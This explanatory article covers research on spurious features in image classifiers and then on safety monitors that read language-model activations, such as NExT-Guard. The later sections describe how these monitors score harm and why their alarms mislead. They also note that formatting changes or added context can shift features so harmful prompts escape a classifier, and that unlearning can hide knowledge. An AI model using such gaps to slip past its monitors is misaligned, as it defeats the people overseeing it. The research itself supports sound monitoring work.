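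Even in an audit, a low share has several possible causes. The classifier may be relying on something other than the disease, such as a hospital mark, or on legitimate signs that the radiologist didn't outline. The heatmap may be too coarse. The convolutional network's Grad-CAM maps had only 10 × 10 cells per X-ray. Their hottest point fell inside the box for 96.4% of the NIH cases of enlarged heart, but for only 5.3% of the Hanoi cases of pleural thickening, a change in the lining of the lungs. The explanation method may also suit the network poorly. This seems true of Grad-CAM on the vision transformer, where its concentration scores barely agreed with those from LIME and SHAP.

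Experts also differ in where they look, so they are not a fixed reference. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) found that heatmaps matched radiologists' gaze less well than radiologists matched one another. But the radiologists agreed only slightly more than their shared tendency to look at the middle of the image would produce. An auditor who finds that only a small share of a heatmap falls inside an expert's outline can learn more by altering the image outside the outline and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

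## Does the model depend on the object or on its surroundings?

Researchers have used the test of altering an image outside the object to score models on photographs of everyday objects. They distinguish learned features that are core, meaning they belong to the object, such as an otter's fur, from those that are spurious, meaning they only tend to accompany it, such as the water around the otter. The same feature can be core for one class and spurious for another. For example, flowers are core for daisies but spurious for monarch butterflies.

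Spurious features cause failures because training rewards a network for predicting its training labels by any means that works. Suppose 95% of the otter photographs in a training set show water, and only 5% of the other photographs do. A network that answers "otter" whenever it detects water gets 95% of both kinds right without learning anything about otters. If half the otters in a new set of photographs are on land, it will miss half of them. As with the hospital marks on X-rays, the problem won't show up in test images from the original collection.

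### From neurons to masks

Real networks usually learn features of both the object and its surroundings. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) introduced a way to measure how much a network depends on each, using ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Outlining every object and background by hand would take far too long, so Singla and Feizi used the neurons of one trained network as detectors.

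1. Pick the neurons that matter most for a class. The network is a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, trained on images that had been deliberately distorted to fool it. Neurons in networks with this "adversarial" training tend to respond to things that people can recognise. The last layer before the output has 2,048 neurons. For each one, Singla and Feizi multiply its average activation by its weight for the class, then keep the five largest products. A neuron with an average activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6, and outranks one with an activation of 0.5 and a weight of 0.8.
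2. Show people what activates each neuron. Five crowd workers look at the five images that activate it most, with heatmaps of the responsible regions and versions of the images altered to activate it even more.
3. Label the neuron. The workers decide whether it responds to the main object, a separate object or the background. A majority for the main object makes it core, and a majority for the other two makes it spurious.
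4. Extend the label to more images. Singla and Feizi take the 65 training images of the class that activate the neuron most. The heatmap for each image becomes a mask, which marks how strongly each pixel belongs to the feature on a scale from 0 to 1.
5. Add random noise to the masked region and measure how far a classifier's accuracy falls. The noise is mild enough to leave the content recognisable. Any classifier can take this test, not only the one that supplied the neurons.

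Step 4 assumes that a neuron responds to the same thing in all 65 images. Singla and Feizi asked other workers to compare the images with the highest and lowest activations among the 65. A majority saw the same thing in both groups for 152 of the 160 spurious neurons.

Those 160 were among 1,160 neurons, five for each of 232 classes, and 93 classes had at least one. All five neurons were spurious for miniskirts, seat belts and space bars. Workers judged this by their own idea of where an object ends, which isn't always clear. For example, a space bar would probably be hard to recognise without the keyboard around it.

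### Ducks and water

Singla and Feizi then tested an ordinary ResNet-50 by adding noise to one feature at a time. Without noise, it recognised 95.4% of the drakes (male ducks). Noise on any spurious region, such as the water, cut its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any core region, such as the head, cut it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature cut accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature.

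The result for the 34 classes is weaker than it may sound, because it can compare the most important spurious feature with the least important core one. A class would qualify if noise on the background lowered accuracy by 25 points and noise on three parts of the object lowered it by 50, 30 and 2. The drake result doesn't have this weakness, since every spurious region mattered more than every core region. But noise on a duck's head leaves the rest of the duck visible, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't show that the duck as a whole is unimportant. Water can also cover more of the picture and so receive more noise. Singla and Feizi found similar trends after equalising the average amount of noise, which corrects for the difference in area but not for the parts of the duck left visible. They also used the images in which each feature was strongest, so the drops on ordinary photographs may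 be smaller.

In one study of four ordinary models, accuracy fell by similar amounts whether noise was added to core or spurious regions. The study concluded that the models didn't distinguish between the two, but a follow-up the next year produced different results.

### Core accuracy, spurious accuracy and relative core sensitivity

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the labels to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious neurons out of 5,000, in 357 classes. They also tested both kinds of noise on the same images, whereas the 2021 study had used different images for each, with masks that could overlap. They combined each image's core masks into one, enlarged it because the original masks often missed part of the object, and treated everything else as surroundings.

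Core accuracy is a model's accuracy with noise outside the core region, and spurious accuracy is its accuracy with noise on the core region. Each is named after the part that stays clean. A model that depends on the object should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy. Relative core sensitivity combines the two:

RCS = 100 × (core − spurious) / (2 × min(a, 1 − a)), where a = (core + spurious) / 2

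With a core accuracy of 0.80 and a spurious accuracy of 0.60, the mean a is 0.70 and the smaller of a and 1 − a is 0.30. The accuracies differ by 0.20, and twice 0.30 is 0.60, so the score is 100 × 0.20 / 0.60 = 33.3.

The denominator corrects for general tolerance of noise. A model that tolerates noise anywhere in the image will have two high accuracies, so the gap between them will be small whatever the model depends on. The denominator is the largest gap possible for a model with the same average accuracy. If the average is 0.70, the two accuracies add up to 1.40, so the gap is largest when they are 1.00 and 0.40, and the denominator is 0.60. A model with accuracies of 0.95 and 0.85 has a gap of 0.10, but its largest possible gap is 0.20, so it scores 50.

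When the average is above 0.5, the denominator equals the sum of the two error rates, so the score depends only on their ratio. In the example, the model makes errors on 20% of images with noise outside the core region and 40% with noise on it. Any model with an average above 0.5 and the same two-to-one ratio scores 33.3, including one with accuracies of 0.99 and 0.98, whose accuracy barely depends on either region being clean.

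Singla and colleagues tested 42 models. Convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbouring areas, had an average score of 41. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and can relate any patch to any other, averaged 23. Transformer versions of CLIP scored lowest. CLIP is trained on images and their captions, and can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet's labels. The table shows four of the models, with accuracies in per cent.

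| Model | No noise | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 92.2 | 84.5 | 57.6 | 46.4 |
| DeiT-B/16 (transformer) | 95.8 | 94.6 | 91.6 | 21.9 |
| ViT-T/16 (small transformer) | 61.1 | 36.8 | 11.7 | 51.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (transformer) | 73.1 | 65.4 | 55.8 | 12.2 |

The ResNet-50 lost 35 points with noise on the object and 8 with noise elsewhere, so it clearly distinguished the object from its surroundings. The new masks and images are the most likely reason for the change from 2021.

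Singla and colleagues conclude that transformers rely more on spurious features, but the figures allow another explanation. DeiT-B/16 lost only 1 point with noise outside the core region, far less than the ResNet-50, yet its score is less than half as high. If noise in a region lowers accuracy, the model must use that region. But a small loss doesn't show that the model ignores the region, because a model might depend entirely on the object and still recognise it through the noise. Developers train DeiT and similar transformers on heavily altered images, which could have this effect, and Singla and colleagues suggest that such training may have influenced the results. A model that uses the surroundings can also score well. ViT-T/16 lost 24 points with noise outside the core region, the most of any model, but it has the fourth-highest score because noise on the object lowered its accuracy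 even more.

### Does relative core sensitivity go with better accuracy elsewhere?

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) provides a partial test. It studies ways to train networks to ignore regions that people have marked as irrelevant. In one dataset of skin lesion photographs, half of the harmless lesions appear next to a colourful patch. An ordinary network correctly classified 96.5% of the harmless lesions with a patch, but only 55.9% of those without one. A model's worst-group accuracy is its accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately.

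The other datasets contained plant leaves, tested with their backgrounds replaced by a uniform colour, and handwritten digits next to a misleading decoy. For ImageNet, Heo and colleagues instead measured relative core sensitivity on about 600 images from six classes. The gradient penalty in the table makes the output less sensitive to the marked regions, and perturbation training uses the most harmful changes it can find to those regions.

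| Training method | RCS (ImageNet) | Worst group, skin | Worst group, leaves | Worst group, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.9 | 55.9% | 54.8% | 10.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 52.5 | 60.2% | 68.2% | 46.2% |
| Perturbation | 58.7 | 64.4% | 78.5% | 51.4% |
| Both | 65.0 | 67.5% | 76.7% | 95.8% |

The rank correlation between the RCS column and worst-group accuracy is 1.0 for skin lesions and digits and 0.8 for leaves. However, there are only four methods, and each column comes from different networks trained on different data. The table therefore suggests that training methods that raise relative core sensitivity also tend to help the worst-served group, but it doesn't show that a network's score predicts that network's failures. Perturbation training also resembles the noise test, so an improvement on ImageNet is unsurprising.

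Singla and colleagues' own training method adds noise outside the core region and penalises gradients there. It raised core accuracy from 52.0% to 63.9% and relative core sensitivity from 62 to 76, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. The same caution applies to these gains, because the method trains networks on the kind of noise that the score uses.

### Sorting photographs by their surroundings

A photograph of an otter on land is a more realistic test than noise on the water. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, use the labelled neurons to find such photographs in the existing data. An image's spuriosity is the average, over all the spurious neurons for its class, of

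(activation − class mean) / class standard deviation

Wang and colleagues rank each class's validation images by spuriosity, the average number of standard deviations by which an image activates the neurons for the object's surroundings above their means. For example, if one neuron for otters responds to water and another to reeds, and a photograph activates them 1.5 and 0.5 standard deviations above their means, its spuriosity is 1.0. A model's spurious gap is its accuracy on the ten highest-ranked images minus its accuracy on the ten lowest-ranked.

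Wang and colleagues tested 89 models, and all of them did worse on the images without the usual cues, by roughly 10 to 30 points. The models tended to have large gaps on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. Gaps also varied about three times as much between classes as between models. They conclude that the training data matters far more than the type of model or training.

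Another possibility is that images without the usual cues are harder for unrelated reasons, such as a partly hidden object, which would also affect every model. This is probably not the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues retrained only the output layers of five models, using the 100 lowest-ranked training images from each class. This reduced the gaps by 10 to 20 points, to below 5, and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on the same number of random images didn't close the gaps. If the low-ranked images were just harder, retraining an output layer would probably not have helped so much.

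In 15.7% of classes, the gap was negative, so models did worse when the spurious cue was present. Accuracy for car wheels was 54.2 points lower on the high-ranked images, which often show a whole car, so a model may name the car instead of the wheel. An average over classes can hide such cases, because negative gaps offset positive ones. Negative gaps may also reflect faults in the labels, since in the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the high-ranked images contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of the low-ranked ones.

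Spurious cues sometimes help even when the labels are right. Singla and colleagues mention a matchstick that lies mostly outside the picture, which their network recognised from the flame. For each class, they compared the images the network wrongly assigned to it with those it assigned correctly. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned images activated the spurious neurons more and the core neurons less, so the surroundings probably caused the errors. In 17 classes the pattern was reversed, and the spurious features helped to distinguish images that belonged to the class from those that didn't.

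Relative core sensitivity and the spurious gap both suggest that adversarial training makes models depend more on an object's surroundings. It lowered the average relative core sensitivity of ResNets from 44 to 38, and adversarially trained models did worse on images without cues than their accuracy on images with cues would predict. The two measures conflict for CLIP, which had the lowest relative core sensitivity but did unusually well on images without the usual cues. (The introduction to *Spuriosity Rankings* describes these findings the other way round, but its detailed results support this version.) The spurious gap is the better guide to how CLIP will perform in unfamiliar settings, because it measures accuracy on real photographs from less common settings. However, it covers only the cues that the workers identified and settings that already occur in ImageNet.

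### Small objects and objects in corners

A model's dependence on surroundings also changes with the size and position of the object. ImageNet's objects are mostly near the centre and fill about half the picture on average. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) cut objects out of the photographs and filled the holes with artificial background. They then pasted the objects at different sizes and positions onto either the original background or a random one from another photograph. The table gives the accuracy of ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network that gets 85.9% on the unaltered photographs.

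| Object's share of the picture | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 59.6% | 50.1% | 20.2% | 15.0% |
| 9/64 | 74.4% | 70.1% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
| 1/4 | 79.8% | 76.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |

For an object in the centre, changing the background lowered performance by 12 points when the object filled a quarter of the picture and by 39 points when it filled a sixteenth. A single score for dependence on surroundings is therefore an average over the object sizes in the test. Some of the loss may be artificial, since the pasted rectangles include a little of the original background and will stand out more against a new one.

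Better ordinary accuracy doesn't guarantee better accuracy in the hard cases. Fatima and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-50, one trained with modern techniques for altering and mixing images. These techniques raised ordinary accuracy from 76.1% to 80.3%, but lowered accuracy for objects of every size when they were placed in the corner of a random background. For the largest objects, it fell from 46.6% to 36.4%.

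They also measured how often ConvNeXt-Base still predicted the right class after they removed the object altogether. It did so more often for classes whose objects are usually small or off-centre, but the correlation was weak.

Object size can also distort the scores. Covering part of an image can mislead a classifier. In one example from *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025), a convolutional network labels a partly blacked-out panda as a soccer ball. Because a transformer can run with some of an image's patches missing, Kang and colleagues instead delete each of the 196 patches in turn and record how much the model's confidence in the correct class falls. One version of their token spuriosity index divides the average fall for patches outside the object's box by the average fall for patches inside it, and the other uses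 the largest fall in each area. A value above 1 means the surroundings had more influence than the object.

For a transformer with ordinary supervised training, the version of the index based on the largest fall averaged 0.64 on images that all three tested models classified correctly, and 0.94 on images that at least one got wrong. The difference comes from small objects. When the box covered 81 to 120 patches, the index was 0.62 for the first set and 0.57 for the second, and for larger boxes it was 0.51 and 0.39. Small objects are harder to recognise, and they also leave more patches outside the box, so the largest fall among them is more likely to be high by chance. The version based on averages shows almost no difference overall (0.54 against 0.51).

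Kang and colleagues compared their index with a similar ratio based on noise. For 59.5% to 79.5% of images, depending on the model and the version of the index, the two measures agreed on whether the model relied mainly on the surroundings. This agreement is hard to judge, because two methods that each flagged a random 15% of images would agree on 74.5%. Computing the index from Grad-CAM heatmaps instead of deleted patches gave results that correlated weakly or not at all with the originals (−0.01 to 0.33).

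### Models that answer questions about images

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) measures spurious gaps in five models that accept both images and text. GPT-4 proposes up to 32 cues, which are things that often accompany an object, such as a road for a fire hydrant. An object detector then finds the images in which each cue is most and least evident. *SpurLens* asks the model, in three wordings, whether the object is present, and keeps the cue with the largest gap between the two sets of images. It repeats the test on images without the object, to see whether the cue leads the model to report the object falsely. The table gives average results on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

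| Model | Finds object, with cue | Finds object, without cue | False reports, with cue | False reports, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

Choosing the largest of many gaps exaggerates the effect of a typical cue, and chance makes the largest gap larger still. Hosseini and colleagues found that the gaps exceeded a random baseline, so chance doesn't account for all of them. They warn against using the results to compare models directly. For example, the newer of the two Qwen models has a smaller recognition gap on COCO (10.5 points against 15.2) but a larger one on a set of ImageNet classes (13.8 against 6.7). Telling three of the models which cue was misleading made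 little difference. The five models tested did not include any of the leading models of late 2026, in which the problem may be larger or smaller.

GPT-4 suggests the cues without any information from inside the tested model, so the method can work on closed models, but this gap is not strictly an explanation-derived score. The method will also miss any cue that GPT-4 doesn't suggest or the detector can't find.

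### Testing for a named concept

The concept score from Kim and colleagues, known as TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), also starts with a cue that somebody has named, but tests for it inside the network. An analyst who suspects that a network uses water to recognise otters finds a concept direction v for water, just as Kim and colleagues did for stripes. The effect of a small nudge along v on an otter picture x is a directional derivative, the rate at which the otter score changes as the activations move along v:

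S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the list of activations at the chosen layer, h is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the otter score, and ∇h is its gradient. The concept score is the share of positive cases:

TCAV = (number of otter pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of otter pictures)

Suppose the layer has two neurons and v is (0.6, 0.8). A picture with a gradient of (2, −1) has S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "water" raises its otter score. A picture with a gradient of (0.5, −1) has S = 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, so the same step lowers it. If 80 of 100 otter pictures have a positive S, the concept score is 0.8.

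Kim and colleagues use a t-test on the scores from repeated training runs to decide whether a concept's score differs reliably from 0.5. A score reliably below 0.5 is also a finding, since it means the concept usually lowers the otter score.

The concept score counts the signs of the derivatives and ignores their size. If water raises the otter score very slightly in every picture, the concept score is 1.0, the same as for a network that depends on water almost completely. At the last layer before the output, the otter score is typically just a weighted sum of activations, so the gradient is the same for every picture and the concept score can only be 0 or 1. Singla and Feizi's method for choosing neurons at that layer accounts for size because it multiplies activations by weights.

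Kim and colleagues found that their scores matched accuracy on altered images in an experiment with planted captions, where they controlled how useful the captions were during training. In general, though, a high concept score doesn't indicate how much accuracy a network will lose when the concept is missing. An analyst who gets a high score for water still needs to test the network on photographs of otters on land to measure that loss.

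## Can a language model's internal features show how safe it is?

The concept scores of Kim and colleagues test for a cue named in advance. In language models, researchers can also search the activations for features connected with harm. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They found features that respond to deception, power-seeking and security flaws in computer code. Templeton and colleagues warned that an active deception feature does not show that a model is deceptive, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. The same feature might activate when the model is asked to summarise a novel about a fraudster.

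Detecting harmful text is a more modest goal, and the method is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

### From activations to an alarm

1. Collect texts that people have labelled as harmful or harmless.
2. Run them through a model and record its activations at one layer.
3. Find a probe direction, or a set of autoencoder features, that separates the two kinds of text.
4. Choose a threshold above which the score sets off an alarm.
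5. On new texts, report the detection rate (the share of harmful texts that set off the alarm) and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless texts that do).

Suppose the harmful texts have average activations of (3, 1) on two neurons and the harmless texts have (1, 2). The simplest probe uses the difference between these averages, (2, −1), as its direction. To score a text, the probe multiplies each activation by the matching entry and adds the results. The average harmful text scores 5 and the average harmless text scores 0. A new text with activations of (2, 1) scores 3, so a probe with a threshold of 2.5 flags it as harmful.

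Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, use autoencoder features to stop a response while a language model is still writing it. The features come from Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, a separate model whose job is to judge whether prompts and responses are harmful. The labels apply to whole texts, but activations belong to single tokens (words or parts of words), so Fang and colleagues take each feature's highest activation anywhere in a text. They then rank the features by

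s = (mean on harmful texts − mean on harmless texts) / (spread on harmful texts + spread on harmless texts)

where the spread is the standard deviation. They typically keep the top 32 features. As each new token arrives, they multiply each feature's activation by its s and add the results to get a risk score. The system interrupts the response if the risk score passes the threshold.

The method that Fang and colleagues call training-free still requires someone to train the autoencoder and label whole texts as harmful or harmless. It avoids labeling individual tokens, which is expensive.

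### Which features separate harmful from harmless text?

Fang and colleagues ranked features in three other ways. F1 treats the feature as an alarm and combines its precision, P (the share of alarms that are right), with its detection rate, R, as 2PR / (P + R). Pearson correlation measures the strength of the linear relationship between the feature's activation and the label. Mutual information measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label, and can detect relationships of any shape.

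These measures can give conflicting results. A simple example has 100 harmful texts, 100 harmless texts and two hypothetical features, each either off or active at a fixed strength. Feature A responds to a narrow subject such as bomb-making, and feature B responds to hostile language in general.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Active on harmful texts | 30% | 80% |
| Active on harmless texts | 0% | 30% |
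| Scaled difference in means (s) | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| F1 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Correlation | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Mutual information | 0.17 bits | 0.19 bits |

The scaled difference ranks A first because A has no spread on harmless texts, while the other three measures rank B first because it catches many more harmful texts. A is the better choice for a monitor that must hardly ever interrupt a harmless conversation. Fang and colleagues report that all four measures ranked their real features very similarly, but give no figures for the agreement.

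The risk score multiplies each feature's s by its activation, so the score depends on the feature's units even though s does not. If A reaches 10 when active and B reaches 1, A adds 6.5 to the risk and B adds 0.58, although their values of s are close (0.65 and 0.58).

### What NExT-Guard achieved

NExT-Guard had an average F1 of 90.8 (out of 100) on three sets of prompts and 84.3 on three sets of responses. The best averages among rival monitors that also check text as it is being written were 84.4 on prompts and 77.0 on responses. NExT-Guard's features come from Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, a guard model that classifies a text once it is complete.

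| Test set | NExT-Guard | Guard's own verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis (prompts) | 88.9 | 75.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 (prompts) | 84.0 | 81.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests (prompts) | 99.5 | 96.9 |
| SafeRLHF (responses) | 88.8 | 63.2 |
| BeaverTails (responses) | 81.2 | 84.8 |
| Aegis 2.0 (responses) | 82.9 | 85.1 |

The improvement on responses comes entirely from SafeRLHF. On the other two sets of responses, the features did slightly worse than the guard's verdict. SimpleSafetyTests contains only harmful prompts, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 100 on it.

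Fang and colleagues conclude that guard models are more aware of risk internally than their verdicts show. They chose the internal features using the labelled training portions of public safety datasets. Another possible explanation is therefore that the features matched the labellers' standards, while the guard models' verdicts followed different ones.

Fang and colleagues had people mark the first harmful token in 300 responses. NExT-Guard tended to interrupt at about the marked point, while two monitors trained on token labels often interrupted earlier, before anything harmful had appeared. The choice of layer also mattered, as features from layer 18 scored about 20 points higher on average than features from layer 9.

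### Why most alarms can be wrong

F1 on a test set says little about how a monitor will perform where harmful prompts are rare. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of harmful prompts and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless ones, and that one prompt in a thousand is harmful. Among 100,000 prompts, 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless prompts. Only 90 of its 5,085 alarms are right, which is 1.8%. In general,

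share of alarms that are right = d × p / (d × p + a × (1 − p))

where d is the detection rate, a is the false-alarm rate and p is the share of prompts that are harmful. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be right and its F1 would be 0.92. At one harmful prompt in a thousand, its F1 is 0.03.

For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. Ruling out a higher rate at 95% confidence would take about 3,300 harmless texts without a false alarm. Feature A had no false alarms on 100 harmless texts, but at the same confidence level its true rate could still be as high as 3%.

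A monitor that checks every token has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it did so on one harmless token in 10,000, and its errors were independent, it would interrupt almost 5% of harmless 500-token responses. Real errors tend to cluster, so the figure would probably be lower, but developers should measure false alarms per response or conversation rather than per token.

A monitor can be worth having even if most of its alarms are wrong. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) gives a customer-service example in which a missed error costs $50 and a false alarm costs $0.42. At these costs, 100 harmful prompts in 100,000 would cost $5,000 without a monitor. The monitor with 90% detection would reduce this to about $2,600, with $500 for the ten prompts it misses and about $2,100 for false alarms. If only ten of the 100,000 prompts were harmful, the cost would be $500 without the monitor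 and about $2,150 with it. The right threshold therefore depends on the costs of errors and on how common harmful prompts are, and neither can be read from the model's activations.

### Recognising harm, causing behaviour and being safe

NExT-Guard scores text using the guard's features, so a given text would get the same score whichever model wrote it. When the features come from the model that wrote the text, it is easy to confuse three claims that need different evidence: that a feature detects harmful text, that it causes the model's behaviour, and that the model is safe.

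Testing whether a feature recognizes harmful text requires measuring its detection and false-alarm rates on texts that weren't used to choose it. The harmless texts should include some on the same subjects as the harmful ones, such as a news report about a bombing or a nurse's question about overdoses. Otherwise a feature that responds only to the subject will look like one that responds to harm.

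The test should also vary how a request is presented. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026) compared the same prompts with and without changes such as an irrelevant sentence, a different format or small edits. In all 27 autoencoders studied, new context and formatting changed the features more strongly and consistently than small edits did. The paper then examined fixed classifiers that use a weighted sum of features to judge whether a prompt is harmful. When a feature's activation changes, the classifier's score changes by that amount multiplied by the feature's weight. For example, if a feature with a weight of 0.5 falls by 2, the score falls by 1, and a harmful prompt that had scored 0.8 above the threshold is no longer flagged.

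The features with the largest weights often weren't the ones that moved. Features that Mei and Ma selected for their consistent movement contributed about twice as much to changes in the score as those with the largest weights. A prompt's original distance from the threshold predicted whether the classifiers would repeatedly misclassify it, with AUCs of 0.863 for a Gemma model and 0.901 for a Llama model. Adding the contributions of the consistently moving features raised the AUCs to 0.935 and 0.958. A single detection rate on plainly worded prompts doesn't measure these repeated errors.

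Showing that a feature causes an output requires an intervention, such as removing the feature and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Munigety did this with GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. Munigety trained an autoencoder and found features that were far more active when a particular name was the right answer than when it was the repeated name.

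These features looked excellent as detectors but were only moderately important in causing the model's answers. Removing one lowered the score of its name by 0.7, while the right name's average lead over the wrong one was 3.73. After Munigety removed fifteen at once, the model still got 98% of the prompts right. The features most specific to one name tended to have weaker effects (correlation −0.56). Ranking features by how well they separate two kinds of text, as detection scores do, can therefore be a poor way to find what drives behaviour.

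When Munigety tested prompts with unfamiliar words, new names and a different sentence structure, the features lost much of their effect on the output, even where their pattern of activity stayed the same. A feature can therefore remain a good detector when it has little effect on the output. Munigety thinks that features in real language models typically cause only part of the output. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from one very small model and one artificial task.

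If removing a feature changes nothing, the result is also hard to interpret, because other parts of the network may have taken over its role. It helps to test whether strengthening the feature has the opposite effect, and to compare the result with removing random features of similar strength. Testing every feature this way is slow, but a preliminary finding may help. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) report that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it can steer behaviour.

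A model's safety depends on what it does in the situations it meets, so assessing it requires testing the model's behaviour in a wide range of them. High activation of a harm feature can be a good sign, because a model must recognise that a request is harmful to refuse it for that reason. If one model recognises harmful requests and refuses them, while another doesn't recognise them and helps, a score based on average harm activation would rate the safer model as more dangerous. Such recognition isn't rare. Fang and colleagues got F1 scores of 80 to 85 from the features of Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model with no special training as a guard.

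An inactive feature doesn't prove that a model is safe, because the set of identified features may be missing the one that matters. Templeton and colleagues describe their set as incomplete. Their autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's activations, leaving up to 35% that no feature described.

Internal evidence can still show that a good result on a behaviour test is misleading. Some developers try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, then check that it can no longer answer questions on the subject. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked inside models that had undergone this process for cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The low test scores were accurate, but they did not show that the knowledge was gone.

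### How often does a feature miss its own subject?

An autoencoder feature gets its label from the texts that activate it most strongly. These texts show what the feature responds to but not what it misses, so a feature labelled "harmful requests" might respond to only some harmful requests.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often features fail to activate on relevant text. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 examples of text that activates it and asked the model to write ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it. They didn't show the model a label for the feature, so a badly worded label couldn't affect the result.

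They applied this to an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on the small language model Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that scored highly for interpretability, 82 responded to half or fewer of the matching texts, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. Most of the misses were genuine, since people who compared the missed texts with the original examples rated 79% of them indistinguishable, close to the 83% for texts that did activate the feature.

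Only about 6% of the interpretable features had a sensitivity of one half or less, but Tian and colleagues could test only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled. They left out features that were too rare to supply 15 examples from two million tokens, and features that often failed to respond to shortened versions of their own examples. Features for unusual dangers are likely to be among the rare ones.

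Larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity. One known cause is that an autoencoder's training rewards it for using as few features as possible. Once it has a feature for algebra, it can use one fewer feature on algebra texts by leaving its general mathematics feature inactive. A general weapons feature could likewise be inactive on texts that mention a specific weapon. Adding up 32 features, as NExT-Guard does, gives some protection against this if the feature for that weapon is among them.

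Features can also respond to too many things. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) found that 18–36% of autoencoder features blended different senses of a word, such as the bank that lends money and the bank of a river. A feature that responds to "kill" might be active both for a threat and for an instruction to stop a computer program. These false alarms would go unnoticed on a test set with few programming questions.

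A feature can be easy to understand without being useful for changing a model's behaviour. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders on three language models. They measured interpretability by asking a language model to describe a feature and then predict which new texts would activate it. To measure usefulness, they strengthened a feature while the model wrote and had another model rate whether the text expressed the intended concept, followed the instructions and read fluently.

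The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. In about 65% of pairs, the more interpretable autoencoder was also the more useful one, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was stronger among autoencoders that used few features at a time (0.54) and absent among those that used many. It also disappeared when Wang and colleagues kept only the features with the largest effects on the model's next word. These results concern steering, so a readable feature could still be a good detector, though the record on detection is mixed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, attempts to use such features for practical work like lie detection generally failed to beat simpler methods.

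### Are single neurons easier to read?

An autoencoder only approximates the model it describes, so scores would be more reliable if researchers could base them on the model's own neurons. Many had given up on interpreting neurons because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In 2026 several groups challenged that view. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that describing a model's computation takes no more neurons than autoencoder features.

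In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in modern language models are understandable. Each neuron has two "poles", the positive and negative halves of its activity. Cammarata estimates that in the model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely.

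In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that the rise from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like. For a fairer comparison, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons from GPT-2 XL. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from better tools and different criteria, not from newer models.

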